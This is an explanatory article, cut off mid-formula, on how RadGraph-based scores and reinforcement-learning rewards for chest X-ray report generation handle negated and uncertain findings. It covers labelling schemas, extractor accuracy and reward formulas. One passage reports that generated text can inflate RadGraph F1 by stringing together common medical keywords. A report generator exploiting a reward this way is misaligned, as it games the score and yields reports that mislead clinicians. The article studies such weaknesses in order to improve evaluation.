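# How RadGraph-based scores and rewards treat negated and uncertain findings in radiology reports

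## Radiology reports, scores and rewards: the background

"No pneumothorax" and "Pneumothorax" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall; a large one collapses the lung and may need urgent drainage. The two wordings lead to different care, so any automatic score for computer-written reports ought to differ greatly between them.

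RadGraph F1 is one such score. RadGraph is a trained language model that picks out the body parts and observations in a radiology report and marks each observation as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain. RadGraph F1 measures how well the marks in a report that a program generated from the image agree with those in the radiologist's own report, called the reference report. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) turned the score into a reward, a number that a report generator learns to increase during training. When the score is used as a reward, its handling of the word "no" affects what the generator writes, as well as how it ranks against other generators.

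### What a chest X-ray report contains

A radiologist writes the report for the doctor who ordered the image. According to *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024), European guidelines recommend four parts: the reason for referral, the technique, the findings (everything observed in the image) and the impression (the diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible diagnoses). Report generators aim to write the findings and the impression, which are both short. In the reports released with *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), the findings section averages 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the impression averages 71.

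Three public collections of chest X-rays recur in this research:

- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images and about 227,800 reports from emergency patients at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*.
- CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, gathered at Stanford Hospital; the 187,711 reports followed in 2024 as CheXpert Plus.
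- Open-i, or IU-Xray, holds just under 4,000 reports from Indiana University, few enough that Delbrouck and colleagues use it only for testing.

Radiologists report the absence of pneumothorax far more often than its presence. Johnson and colleagues ran two rule-based labelling programs over MIMIC-CXR and counted 42,335 studies with pneumothorax reported as absent and 9,317 with it reported as present. In CheXpert Plus, the pneumothorax label is negative for 25.22% of images and positive for 8.71%.

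Radiologists often state that a condition is absent when they could leave it out of the report. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the frequency of these statements to the indication, the line that explains why the patient came for an X-ray. Among reports that did not call pneumothorax present or uncertain, 42.7% explicitly said it was absent, rather than not mentioning it, when the indication mentioned it, compared with 9.1% when the indication did not. The corresponding figures were 25.0% and 8.9% for pneumonia, and 23.4% and 8.0% for edema (fluid in the lungs). Of the thirteen conditions tested, only cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) showed no significant difference.

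So radiologists usually deny a finding to answer somebody's question, and many readers do not take silence as a denial. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) cites a survey in which half of the referring doctors believed that if a report did not mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it. This is a problem for a generator that receives only the image. For the same normal X-ray, one radiologist may write "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and another "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia", and as Nguyen and colleagues point out, nothing in the image favours either. A true denial can then count as an error because the reference report lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reports in the standard MIMIC-CXR test set deny fewer conditions than those in the training set, with averages of 0.255 and 0.485 per report.

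Radiologists hedge, or leave a finding open, for a different reason. McCoubrie writes that radiological reasoning is probabilistic and that most if not all studies contain some uncertainty. One MIMIC-CXR report notes opacities at the base of both lungs that "could be due to atelectasis but superimposed infection cannot be excluded" (atelectasis is a partly collapsed lung). Radiologists hedge about pneumonia more than about most conditions. In MIMIC-CXR, 17,789 studies carry an uncertain label for pneumonia and 15,769 a positive one. In CheXpert Plus, 8.40% of images carry an uncertain label for it and 2.70% a positive one. These figures are rough. When a radiologist labelled 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, the two labelling programs' agreement with him, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only about 0.5 for uncertain pneumonia but above 0.9 for negated pneumothorax.

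The line between negation and uncertainty is unsettled. Irvin and colleagues give "no evidence of pulmonary edema" as a model example of a negative finding, but Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, lists "no evidence of" among the phrases that make a report less certain. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" leaves the finding open, but a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation will label it as a denial. Irvin and colleagues had to add a separate stage to their labeller to catch this. Radiologists often use "hedge" only for evasion and approve of uncertainty stated honestly, though the two can look identical in a written report.

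### Comparing a generated report with a reference

Most automatic scores for generated reports are reference-based, meaning that a program compares the generated text with the radiologist's report for the same image and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Early scores count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a deduction if the text is too short. Such counts can miss differences in negation. *X-ray Made Simple* (2024) compares a sentence that asserts a definite focal consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and denies a pneumothorax with one that reads "There is no focal consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax". The sentences disagree about consolidation, but BLEU-1, the single-word version, is above 0.6 because they share most of their words.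 Even the "no" counts as a match, although it negates only the pneumothorax in the first sentence and also negates the consolidation in the second. Counting longer sequences solves the problem at most partly, since BLEU stops at four words and, as *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) observes, the negating word can be far from the disease it negates. In a whole report, a missing negation barely changes the score. If a generated copy of a 50-word reference lacks only the "no" before "pneumothorax", its BLEU-1 is 0.98 and its BLEU-4 about 0.95. If the copy keeps the "no" but replaces "heart enlargement" with "cardiomegaly", a harmless synonym that *RadSight* (2026) uses as an example, its BLEU-1 is 0.96, so the synonym lowers the score about twice as much as the reversed diagnosis.

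Researchers developed clinical scores such as RadGraph F1 in response to this weakness, but these have not replaced the older scores. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that the field still lacks a standard set of measures.

### Precision, recall and F1

RadGraph F1 compares two sets of extracted items instead of two strings of words. Let $n_{\text{gen}}$ be the number of items in the generated report's set, $n_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the reference's set, and $m$ the number of matches. Precision is the share of generated items that match, $m/n_{\text{gen}}$. Recall is the share of reference items that the generated report recovers, $m/n_{\text{ref}}$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and putting in the two fractions reduces it to a simple count:

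$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{gen}} + n_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference set has three items: effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiomegaly and atelectasis. The generated set has two, effusion and edema. Only effusion matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. If the generator adds cardiomegaly, F1 rises to 4/(3 + 3), about 0.67. If it instead adds a fracture, which is not in the reference set, F1 falls to 2/(3 + 3), about 0.33.

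The formula weights all matches equally, so a match on "pneumothorax" counts as much as a match on "small". It gives no credit for the many conditions that neither report mentions, so a denial affects F1 only if at least one report states it and RadGraph extracts it. The score otherwise depends on what goes into the sets and what counts as a match, and the several versions of RadGraph F1 define these differently.

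### From score to reward

A report generator normally first learns to imitate radiologists' reports by predicting each next word, with every word weighted equally in training. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, argue that this favours stock phrases over rare but important findings.

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to improve a score. The generator samples a report, a program scores it against the reference, and the training step makes that report more or less likely according to the score. Sampling is necessary because F1 is computed from counts of matches, which do not vary smoothly with the generator's parameters, so F1 has no usable gradient. The probability of the sampled report does vary smoothly, so training uses its gradient, multiplied by the reward.

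F1 makes a clumsy multiplier on its own, because it is never negative: each sampled report would get some push upwards, and only the differences between pushes, averaged over very many samples, would carry information. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of learning. In self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, devised for captions of ordinary photographs, the update is

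$$\Delta\theta \propto \big(r(Y) - r(\bar{Y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y)$$

$\theta$ is the generator's parameters, $Y$ is the sampled report, $r(Y)$ is its reward, and $p_\theta(Y)$ is the generator's probability of producing it. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y)$ makes $Y$ more likely. In the original method, the baseline $r(\bar{Y})$ is the reward of the text the generator produces by taking the most likely word at every step. Delbrouck and colleagues, who use SCST for their RadGraph reward, describe their baseline as the expected reward of texts sampled during training. With a baseline of 0.35, a report that scores 0.40 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.30 becomes less likely.

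Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The generator samples $N$ reports for the same image, and the group supplies the baseline. Lu and colleagues, who apply GRPO to chest X-rays, give the advantage of report $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of report $i$, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation over the group. A positive advantage makes the report more likely, a negative one less likely.

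Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the absolute size of the penalty for a wrong negation matters less than its size relative to the other variation in the group. For example, four reports with rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and rewards of 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60 produce exactly the same advantages. If the four reports differed only in whether they denied the pneumothorax, even a tiny gap in reward would produce advantages as large as a wide gap would. But sampled reports usually differ in many places at once, so a missing "no" is only one of many differences, such as missing adjectives, that affect the advantages. SCST does not rescale rewards this way, so a small penalty has a small effect.

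In their basic form, both methods assign a single number to the whole report. Lu and colleagues note that GRPO gives the words "There is" the same credit as "effusion". The word "no" gets no special weight either. Training can distinguish the words that raised the reward from those that lowered it only by comparing many samples.

*EditGRPO* (2025), another reinforcement-learning method for chest X-ray reports, reports that GREEN, a score that relies on a large language model, agrees more closely with human evaluators than RadGraph F1 does. But it notes that such scores are much slower and need much more computation. This matters in training, where every sampled report has to be scored.

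A rising reward does not guarantee better reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows two candidate reports of which the less readable and less clinically useful gets the higher RadGraph F1, and explains that a text can inflate the score by stringing together common medical keywords. A reader can easily spot that failure, but a fluent report that is missing one "no" looks sound, so it matters whether the reward falls in proportion to how wrong the statement is. When the radiologist wrote "no pneumothorax", a generator may assert one, call it possible, or not mention it. When there is a pneumothorax, the generator may get only the size wrong. These errors differ greatly in how much they could harm a patient, and during this stage of training the generator learns about them only through the reward.

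## The labels RadGraph gives to an observation

RadGraph F1 can distinguish between asserting, denying and doubting a finding only if the extractor, the trained RadGraph model, labels them differently. For example, it can penalise an invented pneumothorax more heavily than a hedged one only if the two receive different labels.

### Four entity types and three relations

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, designed the labelling scheme, or schema, to cover most of the clinical content of a report while staying simple enough for radiologists to annotate quickly and consistently. Three radiologists tried out drafts in pilot rounds of about 15 reports, and their feedback shaped the final version. The basic unit is the entity, a continuous span of one or more words. Each entity gets one of four labels:

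- ANAT-DP is for anatomy, such as "lung", including words that narrow it down, such as "left" in "left lung".
- OBS-DP is for an observation that is definitely present.
- OBS-DA is for an observation that is definitely absent.
- OBS-U is for an observation whose presence is uncertain.

In RadGraph, observations include anything visible in the image, not just diseases, as well as general words such as "increased". Words that describe an observation are also observations, so "small" in "small effusion" has its own label. Jain and colleagues chose this because the line between a finding and its description is often unclear, especially when one descriptive word modifies another. Anatomy has only one label, so the schema cannot mark a body part as absent or uncertain.

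A relation is a directed link between two entities. "Modify" links a describing word to the word it describes, as from "small" to "effusion". "Located at" links an observation to a body part. "Suggestive of" links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as from "consolidation" to "pneumonia". In the training data, 61.0% of relations are "modify", 34.4% "located at" and 4.7% "suggestive of". None of them expresses negation. "Suggestive of" comes closest to expressing doubt, but it records only the inference, and the inferred observation still needs its own label.

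### Sentences with published labels

On the page where Jain and colleagues released the dataset, they give one complete annotated report. The radiologist wrote that the lungs were clear and that the cardiomediastinal and hilar contours (the outlines of the heart, the centre of the chest and the lung roots) were normal, and ended with "There are no pleural effusions or pneumothorax". The annotation is as follows:

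| Word | Label | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| lungs | ANAT-DP | |
| clear | OBS-DP | located at "lungs" |
| cardiomediastinal | ANAT-DP | |
| hilar | ANAT-DP | |
| contours | ANAT-DP | modifies "cardiomediastinal" and "hilar" |
| normal | OBS-DP | located at "cardiomediastinal" and "hilar" |
| pleural | ANAT-DP | |
| effusions | OBS-DA | located at "pleural" |
| pneumothorax | OBS-DA | |

Eight of the report's seventeen words have no label: "the", "and", "or", "there", three instances of "are", and "no". So "no" is not an entity, and RadGraph records the negation only through the label OBS-DA on the words that "no" applies to.

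The annotator works out how far the "no" reaches, here across "or" to "pneumothorax", and records the negation in the label of each observation it covers. This is an improvement on counting words because there is no separate "no" that could match one from an unrelated sentence, as can happen in BLEU. But the label is the only record of the negation. If the extractor mislabels "pneumothorax" as OBS-DP here, its output for that word is the same as for a report that asserts a pneumothorax.

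Negating a finding does not change the label on its anatomy. "Pleural" is ANAT-DP in "no pleural effusions" and would also be ANAT-DP in "large pleural effusions", so one of the phrase's two entities keeps the same label whether the report asserts or denies the effusions. "No pneumothorax" has only one entity, and its label changes when the finding is negated.

When a report denies a finding, RadGraph also labels descriptive words such as "overt" as absent. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies*, show the labels for a short impression that reports mild fluid overload and denies overt pulmonary edema. "Mild", "fluid" and "overload" are OBS-DP, "pulmonary" is ANAT-DP, and both "overt" and "edema" are OBS-DA, so the denial of one condition produces two absent entities.

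A wordier denial produces more absent entities. In their 2022 paper on the RadGraph reward, Delbrouck and colleagues show the extractor's output for a report that includes the phrase "no other acute interval changes". The extractor labelled "acute", "interval" and "changes" OBS-DA, and would presumably do the same for the shorter "no acute interval change". The phrase means only that nothing important has happened since the last X-ray, yet it produces three absent entities where "no pneumothorax" produces one. The count depends on how many describing words the radiologist used, not on how urgent the finding would be.

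In the same examples, the extractor labelled "supervening" and "pneumonia" OBS-U in the hedged phrase "supervening pneumonia would have to be considered". Like "no", the words that express the doubt have no label of their own.

*RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the dataset, adds two examples of denial. In "no evidence of pneumothorax", "pneumothorax" can be labelled OBS-DA. The schema has no separate label for the weaker denial that some radiologists read into this phrase. In "cardiac silhouette is not enlarged", "enlarged" is labelled OBS-DA and linked to "silhouette", which is labelled ANAT-DP.

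### Hard cases

Other common sentences have no published annotation, so their labels have to be worked out from the definitions. "Opacity may represent pneumonia" is easy to label. The radiologist saw the opacity, so it is OBS-DP. The pneumonia is uncertain, so it is OBS-U, and a "suggestive of" link runs from the opacity to the pneumonia. *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, 2025), the data release for a larger successor to RadGraph, supports this reading because it lists "could represent a mass" as an example of an uncertain observation.

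The schema uses a single label, OBS-U, for all degrees of uncertainty. Under its definitions, "pneumonia" is OBS-U in both "likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded", although the two phrases may lead to different treatment. A report generator can therefore replace one phrase with the other and change the meaning without changing the label.

In "The lungs are clear", the word "clear" is labelled OBS-DP (definitely present), as in the annotated report above. The label records whether the word applies to the image, and a word that applies may describe a healthy lung, so "definitely present" does not mean "abnormal". *RadGraph-XL* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2024) lists "normal" and "unremarkable" among the most frequent entities, with 3,619 and 1,840 occurrences as OBS-DP. Together they account for about 6.6% of all observations labelled present.

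RadGraph can give opposite labels to observations in two sentences that mean the same thing. It labels "normal" as present in "The heart size is normal", but "enlarged" as absent in "the heart is not enlarged". The two sentences have no observation in common.

The guidance for "clear" may also have changed between versions. In an appendix on difficult cases, Delbrouck and colleagues recommend marking observations as uncertain where terms "like 'clear' and 'grossly'" make the statement ambiguous, and give "grossly unremarkable" as an example. They do not specify which uses of "clear" they mean, but an annotator who marked "lungs are clear" as uncertain would contradict the 2021 example.

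"No definite effusion" is harder to label. Radiologists often add "definite" to allow for an effusion too small to see, which would suit OBS-U. But in the nearest published example, an impression that Chen and colleagues analyse, "overt" and "edema" are both OBS-DA, even though denying overt edema leaves room for subtle edema. By analogy, "effusion" would also be OBS-DA, and the label would not reflect the caution in the original wording.

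In "cannot exclude pneumothorax", the definitions imply that "pneumothorax" should be labeled OBS-U, since the radiologist has neither asserted nor denied it. The extractor learns to label such phrases from the annotated reports, without hand-written rules for them.

The 2021 RadGraph schema describes a single image and has no label for a finding that used to be there, such as the effusion in "resolved effusion". An annotator could reasonably label "effusion" definitely absent (OBS-DA), because it has gone, and "resolved" definitely present (OBS-DP), because the resolution is a fact about the current image. Another might label both words OBS-DP because the phrase contains no negation. Only the first choice gives "effusion" the same label it would get in "no effusion".

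Jain and colleagues report that a radiologist labelled the phrase "with suggestion of osteopenia" (low bone density) OBS-DP, while the extractor labelled it OBS-U. They attribute the disagreement to the schema's three coarse levels of certainty rather than calling it a plain mistake by the extractor. Radiologists also disagreed with each other about whether "distal tip" was present or uncertain in a phrase about a device "with distal tip not clearly seen". The tip certainly exists, but its position in the image is in doubt, and the label does not specify whether it describes the tip's existence or its position.

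### How often each label occurs

Radiologists annotated the 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in the development data, one radiologist per report. Jain and colleagues used 425 of them to train the extractor and 75 to tune it. The training reports contain 12,388 entities. Of these, 5,046 (40.7%) are observations labelled present (OBS-DP), 1,389 (11.2%) absent (OBS-DA) and 587 (4.7%) uncertain (OBS-U). The remaining 43.3% are anatomy entities (ANAT-DP).

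Jain and colleagues then ran the extractor on 220,763 other MIMIC-CXR reports. It labeled 2,386,057 observations as present (about 69%), 803,288 as absent (23%) and 273,301 as uncertain (8%), which averages to 10.8, 3.6 and 1.2 per report. These counts include the extractor's errors, but the uncertain share is close to the 8.4% in the hand-annotated training data.

The proportions vary between hospitals. In 500 CheXpert reports from Stanford, the extractor found an average of 12.9 present, 2.0 absent and 1.0 uncertain observations per report. Stanford's radiologists appear to deny findings less often than Boston's do. RadGraph-XL contains another 500 chest X-ray reports from Stanford, annotated by radiologists, with almost as many uncertain observations (946) as absent ones (987). This may differ from the CheXpert figures because Delbrouck and colleagues selected their reports for a balance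 of diseases, or because the annotation advice was newer.

Rare labels have little influence on most scores. In a report with about fifteen observations and a dozen anatomy terms, one hedged diagnosis is a small part of the total, even if the doctor ordered the image to check for it.

### How accurately the extractor assigns the labels

To test the extractor, Jain and colleagues had two radiologists independently annotate 50 MIMIC-CXR reports and 50 CheXpert reports. An extracted entity counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its label match the radiologist's annotation. The table shows the extractor's F1 for each label, averaged over the two radiologists' annotations, and the F1 between the two radiologists.

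| Label | Extractor, MIMIC-CXR | Extractor, CheXpert | Radiologists, MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAT-DP | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.994 | 0.944 |
| OBS-DP | 0.922 | 0.884 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| OBS-DA | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.996 | 0.960 |
| OBS-U | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.953 | 0.757 |

The extractor handles plain denials well. Its F1 is higher for OBS-DA than for OBS-DP on reports from both hospitals, although it had fewer than a third as many training examples for OBS-DA. Radiologists also agree most about absent observations. A likely reason is that most denials combine one of a few opening phrases with conditions from a short list.

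Uncertain observations are much harder to label, for reasons that seem to differ between the hospitals. On the MIMIC-CXR reports, the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.953 but the extractor reached only 0.700, so it failed on labels that people found clear. On the CheXpert reports, the radiologists reached only 0.757 and the extractor 0.714. A better model could do little to raise the CheXpert score, because the radiologists had no settled answer for it to learn.

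These figures are based on few uncertain entities, about 43 in the MIMIC-CXR test reports and about 55 in the CheXpert ones, averaged over the two annotators. If the extractor and a radiologist mark the same number of entities, an F1 of 0.700 on 43 entities means about 13 have no match, so a few different decisions would change the score noticeably. F1 also combines different kinds of error. An unmatched OBS-U entity may have the wrong label or the wrong boundaries, or the extractor may have missed it.

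The radiologists agreed less on CheXpert than on MIMIC-CXR. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.974 for entities on MIMIC-CXR and 0.829 on CheXpert. For relations, it was 0.841 and 0.397. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hospitals have different shares of intensive-care patients and the Stanford radiologists pack more findings into fewer sentences. Many of the disagreements are unrelated to certainty. For example, in "bands of coarse linear opacity", one annotator linked all three describing words to "opacity" and another linked them in a chain. Such choices affect the versions of RadGraph F1 that use relations. The extractor is least reliable on "suggestive of", the relation that often accompanies a hedge, with an F1 of 0.685 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.588 on CheXpert.

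### What RadGraph2 and RadGraph-XL changed

RadGraph2 kept the anatomy label and the three observation labels, with the same meanings. Khanna and colleagues added eight labels for change since an earlier image. Four are for conditions (new, worse, improved, resolved), three are for medical devices and one is for "no change". They re-annotated the 600 original reports and added 200 more.

The definitions stayed the same, but some words moved to other labels. Jain and colleagues gave "increased" as an example of an observation, but in "pleural effusion has increased" it is now labeled as a change for the worse. "Change" in "no change" gets the label for no change, whereas the 2021 extractor marks it as an absent observation. "Resolved" also gets its own label, with a "modify" link to the finding, so the extractor's output can now record that an opacity has gone. But the 800 reports contain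 only 28 such entities, which gives the extractor very few examples to learn from. Khanna and colleagues also note that the schema cannot directly express an uncertain change, such as a possible increase.

In their comparison with the original extractor, on the entities common to both datasets, the new model did better on uncertain observations (OBS-U) but worse on absent ones (OBS-DA). F1 for OBS-U rose from 0.700 to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.714 to 0.812 on CheXpert, while F1 for OBS-DA fell from 0.952 to 0.813 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.910 to 0.823 on CheXpert. This would be a poor trade-off for a score meant to catch reversed negations, since absent findings are about three times as common as uncertain ones. The comparison may not be exact, because the original extractor's figures are identical to those Jain and colleagues published in 2021, before the re-annotation. The two models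 may therefore have been tested on different versions of the test reports.

Khanna and colleagues report a kappa of at least 0.9943 between their annotators, far above the 2021 figure for CheXpert. This is little evidence that hedges have become easier to label, because the annotators were correcting existing labels and had instructions to focus on changes and leave most other entities as they were.

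RadGraph-XL extended the schema to more kinds of image. Its 2,300 reports cover CT scans of the chest and of the abdomen and pelvis, MR scans of the brain, and chest X-rays. Delbrouck and colleagues kept the three observation labels and added two for anatomy, so that annotators can mark a gallbladder as absent or an adrenal gland as uncertain. Two radiologists annotated each report and a third resolved their disagreements. Average agreement was lowest for chest X-rays, at 53.58%.

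On the new test reports, which cover all the image types, the RadGraph-XL extractor reached an F1 of 0.90 for OBS-DA, 0.85 for OBS-DP and 0.77 for OBS-U. The original extractor scored 0.71, 0.61 and 0.81 on the same reports. The original extractor's higher score on uncertain observations is unexpected, and the paper does not discuss it. Delbrouck and colleagues pooled the original RadGraph data with the new reports before splitting them, so some of the test reports may come from the original data, which could have helped the older model.

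The score of 0.71 for absent observations is a reason for caution about using the original extractor beyond chest X-rays. Its precision on these observations was 0.65, so about a third of the entities it marked as absent did not match the radiologists' annotation. Chen and colleagues had already used it to score summaries of CT and MR reports, after one radiologist checked its output and judged the entities correct. They acknowledge that this check was subjective and not systematic.

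The larger dataset did not measurably improve performance on chest X-rays. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a model on everything except the 100 original test reports, then tested it on those. Its F1 averaged over the entity labels was 0.862, the same as the original extractor's. They do not break this score down by label, so it is unclear whether the new model handles uncertain or negated findings any better.

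In a small reader study, Delbrouck and colleagues applied the new extractor to 20 ultrasound reports about blood clots in the deep veins, a kind of report not included in its training data. A radiologist checked the 265 entities it produced and flagged nine, six of them for errors of presence or certainty. The extractor twice missed negation expressed by the noun "loss", marking "loss of phasicity" (the loss of the normal variation in blood flow with breathing) and "loss of normal response" as present where the radiologist wanted absent. It also marked two uncertain entities as present and two present ones as uncertain.

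### How a wrong label becomes a wrong reward

According to PyPI's *RadGraph*, the scoring function in the official software package takes generated and reference texts, runs the extractor on both, and returns a reward for each pair. Because no radiologist annotates reports while a generator trains, the extractor's labels for the radiologist's own report serve as the correct answer, even if some are wrong.

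Suppose a radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and the extractor wrongly labels "pneumothorax" OBS-DA (definitely absent). If a generated report says "no pneumothorax", its label is also OBS-DA, so it gets credit for a match even though the radiologist did not rule out pneumothorax. A generated report that says "possible pneumothorax" preserves the radiologist's doubt, but its label is OBS-U (uncertain), which does not match. It therefore gets a lower reward than the report that wrongly denies the finding.

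Errors can also remove credit without creating any elsewhere. If the reference contains "suggestion of osteopenia" and the generated report contains only "osteopenia", the radiologist in the documented case would have labelled both OBS-DP. The extractor labels the reference OBS-U, so the entities don't match. If both reports contain "suggestion of osteopenia", the extractor will probably give both the same label, and the entities will match whether or not that label is right. A consistent misreading therefore does the most harm when the two reports word the same finding differently.

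If we treat the extractor's F1 on MIMIC-CXR as the chance that it labels an entity correctly, and assume that its errors in the two reports are independent, we can roughly estimate how often it labels a finding correctly in both. If both reports negate the finding in different words, the probability is about 0.952 × 0.952, or 0.91. If both describe it as uncertain, the probability is about 0.700 × 0.700, or 0.49, so a correct expression of uncertainty in new wording would get credit only about half the time. The true figure is probably higher for common phrases, on which the extractor rarely errs, and lower for unusual ones.

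The accuracy figures also come only from reports that radiologists wrote. The extractor may make more errors on the clumsy or broken sentences that a generator can produce during training.

Averaging over many samples removes random errors from the reward, but not systematic ones. If the extractor always misreads a certain phrase, every sampled report with that phrase gets the same wrong reward, and training keeps pushing the generator in the same wrong direction. The risk is greatest for observations labeled uncertain, which is the rarest and least reliable of the three labels. Delbrouck and colleagues found in 2022 that their reward-trained generator produced almost no uncertain observations.

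## How RadGraph F1 turns matched entities into a score

After the extractor labels the entities in both reports, a matching rule determines which ones count as matches. If the reference reads "no pleural effusion" and the generated report reads "pleural effusion", both "pleural" and "effusion" match when the rule compares only words, but only "pleural" matches when it also compares labels. All versions of RadGraph F1 compare labels, but they treat relations differently, which can halve the score for this pair of phrases.

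### Two earlier rewards: fact_ENT and fact_ENTNLI

Before RadGraph existed, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, trained report generators on a reward that compared only words. This reward, fact_ENT, uses a named entity recogniser to pick out the medical terms in the generated and reference reports, then computes the F1 of the two sets of terms. In their example, the reference contains "There is no left pleural effusion", while the generated report describes a left-sided pleural effusion that has grown to moderate size. The two reports share only the entities "pleural" and "effusion", so the generated report's entire fact_ENT score of 33.3 out of 100 comes from a statement that contradicts the reference.

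This reward does not penalize a generator for asserting a disease that the radiologist denied, as long as it uses the same words. Miura and colleagues wanted to stop generators from overstating disease, so they added a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

The extended reward, fact_ENTNLI, checks each entity $e$ in one report against the other report. It takes the sentence that contains $e$, finds the most similar sentence in the other report, and runs the NLI model on the pair. If $E$ is the set of entities in the other report, the credit for $e$ is

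$$\phi(e, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and the NLI result is not contradiction} \\ 1 & \text{if the NLI result is entailment} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Precision is the average credit over the generated report's entities, recall is the average over the reference's, and fact_ENTNLI is their harmonic mean. In the effusion example, the two sentences contradict each other, so both "pleural" and "effusion" in the generated report lose credit. The second line of the formula can also add credit. If the reference contains "the heart is enlarged" and the NLI model labels "cardiomegaly is present" as entailed by it, "cardiomegaly" gets credit even though the reference never uses the word.

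The reward depends on the accuracy of the NLI model. Miura and colleagues first trained one on 13,000 general clinical sentence pairs, and it classified just 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly. They then used hand-written rules to extract 6,000 more training pairs from MIMIC-CXR. For example, they labeled two sentences contradictory if both were about the same entities and one negated the other. Accuracy rose to 77.8% on a test set of 480 pairs annotated by a medical expert and a language-processing expert. Errors can also arise before the NLI step if BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts using a language model's internal representations, picks the wrong sentence for comparison.

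### Whether labels can replace the inference model

In their 2022 paper on the RadGraph reward, Delbrouck and colleagues argue that their simplest score, RG_E, covers what both fact_ENT and fact_ENTNLI measure. RG_E gives credit for an entity only if its text and label both match. A contradiction changes the observation's label, so RG_E can penalise it "in the same fashion" as fact_ENTNLI. They also claim that RG_E has the advantage of needing no separate model to pair up sentences, and that its extractor was trained on chest X-ray reports, whereas fact_ENT relies on a general-purpose biomedical recogniser.

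The main step of the argument holds for the observation itself, because an "effusion" labelled OBS-DP (definitely present) cannot match one labelled OBS-DA (definitely absent). The extractor's high F1 for absent observations and the NLI model's 77.8% accuracy measure different things, but they suggest that the label identifies a plain denial more reliably than the NLI model does. The extractor is much weaker on uncertain observations, so any advantage there is doubtful.

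RG_E penalises contradictions slightly differently from fact_ENTNLI. The NLI model in fact_ENTNLI compares whole sentences, so every entity in a contradicted sentence loses credit. If the generated report asserts a pleural effusion that the radiologist denied, both "pleural" and "effusion" lose credit under fact_ENTNLI. Under RG_E, only "effusion" does, because "pleural" is labelled as anatomy and anatomy labels don't distinguish present from absent.

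Labels also reveal a contradiction only when both reports use the same word. "The heart is enlarged" contradicts "The heart size is normal", but "enlarged" and "normal" are separate entities, each labelled OBS-DP. RG_E counts one missing and one extra observation, just as it would if the generated report had replaced "normal" with an irrelevant remark. RG_E also gives no credit for a paraphrase that a good NLI model would recognise, such as "not enlarged" for "normal".

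Label matching is stricter than fact_ENTNLI when the generated report changes the degree of certainty. Suppose the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" and the generator wrote "possible pneumonia". RG_E gives "pneumonia" no credit, because it is labelled OBS-DP in the first report and OBS-U in the second. fact_ENTNLI gives it full credit unless the NLI model classifies this as a contradiction, because a neutral result is enough when the word occurs in both reports. Label matching is more lenient than fact_ENTNLI, however, towards the anatomy in a contradicted phrase.

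RG_E pools the entities of the whole report, which avoids sentence-pairing errors but discards which sentence each entity came from. A negated left "effusion" in the generated report can therefore match a negated right "effusion" in the radiologist's report.

The extractor's specialised training is an advantage, since the recogniser in fact_ENT does not mark presence or absence. The argument holds for direct reversals in which both reports use the same word for the finding, but it does not show that RG_E can do everything the NLI model was meant to do.

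### The simple, partial and complete scores

Delbrouck and colleagues define three scores. Each turns a report into a set of tuples (short ordered lists) and computes the F1 of the generated report's set against the reference's. The scores differ in what goes into a tuple:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{simple } (RG_E)&: \quad (v_i,\ l_i) \\
\text{partial } (RG_{ER})&: \quad (v_i,\ l_i,\ \epsilon_i) \\
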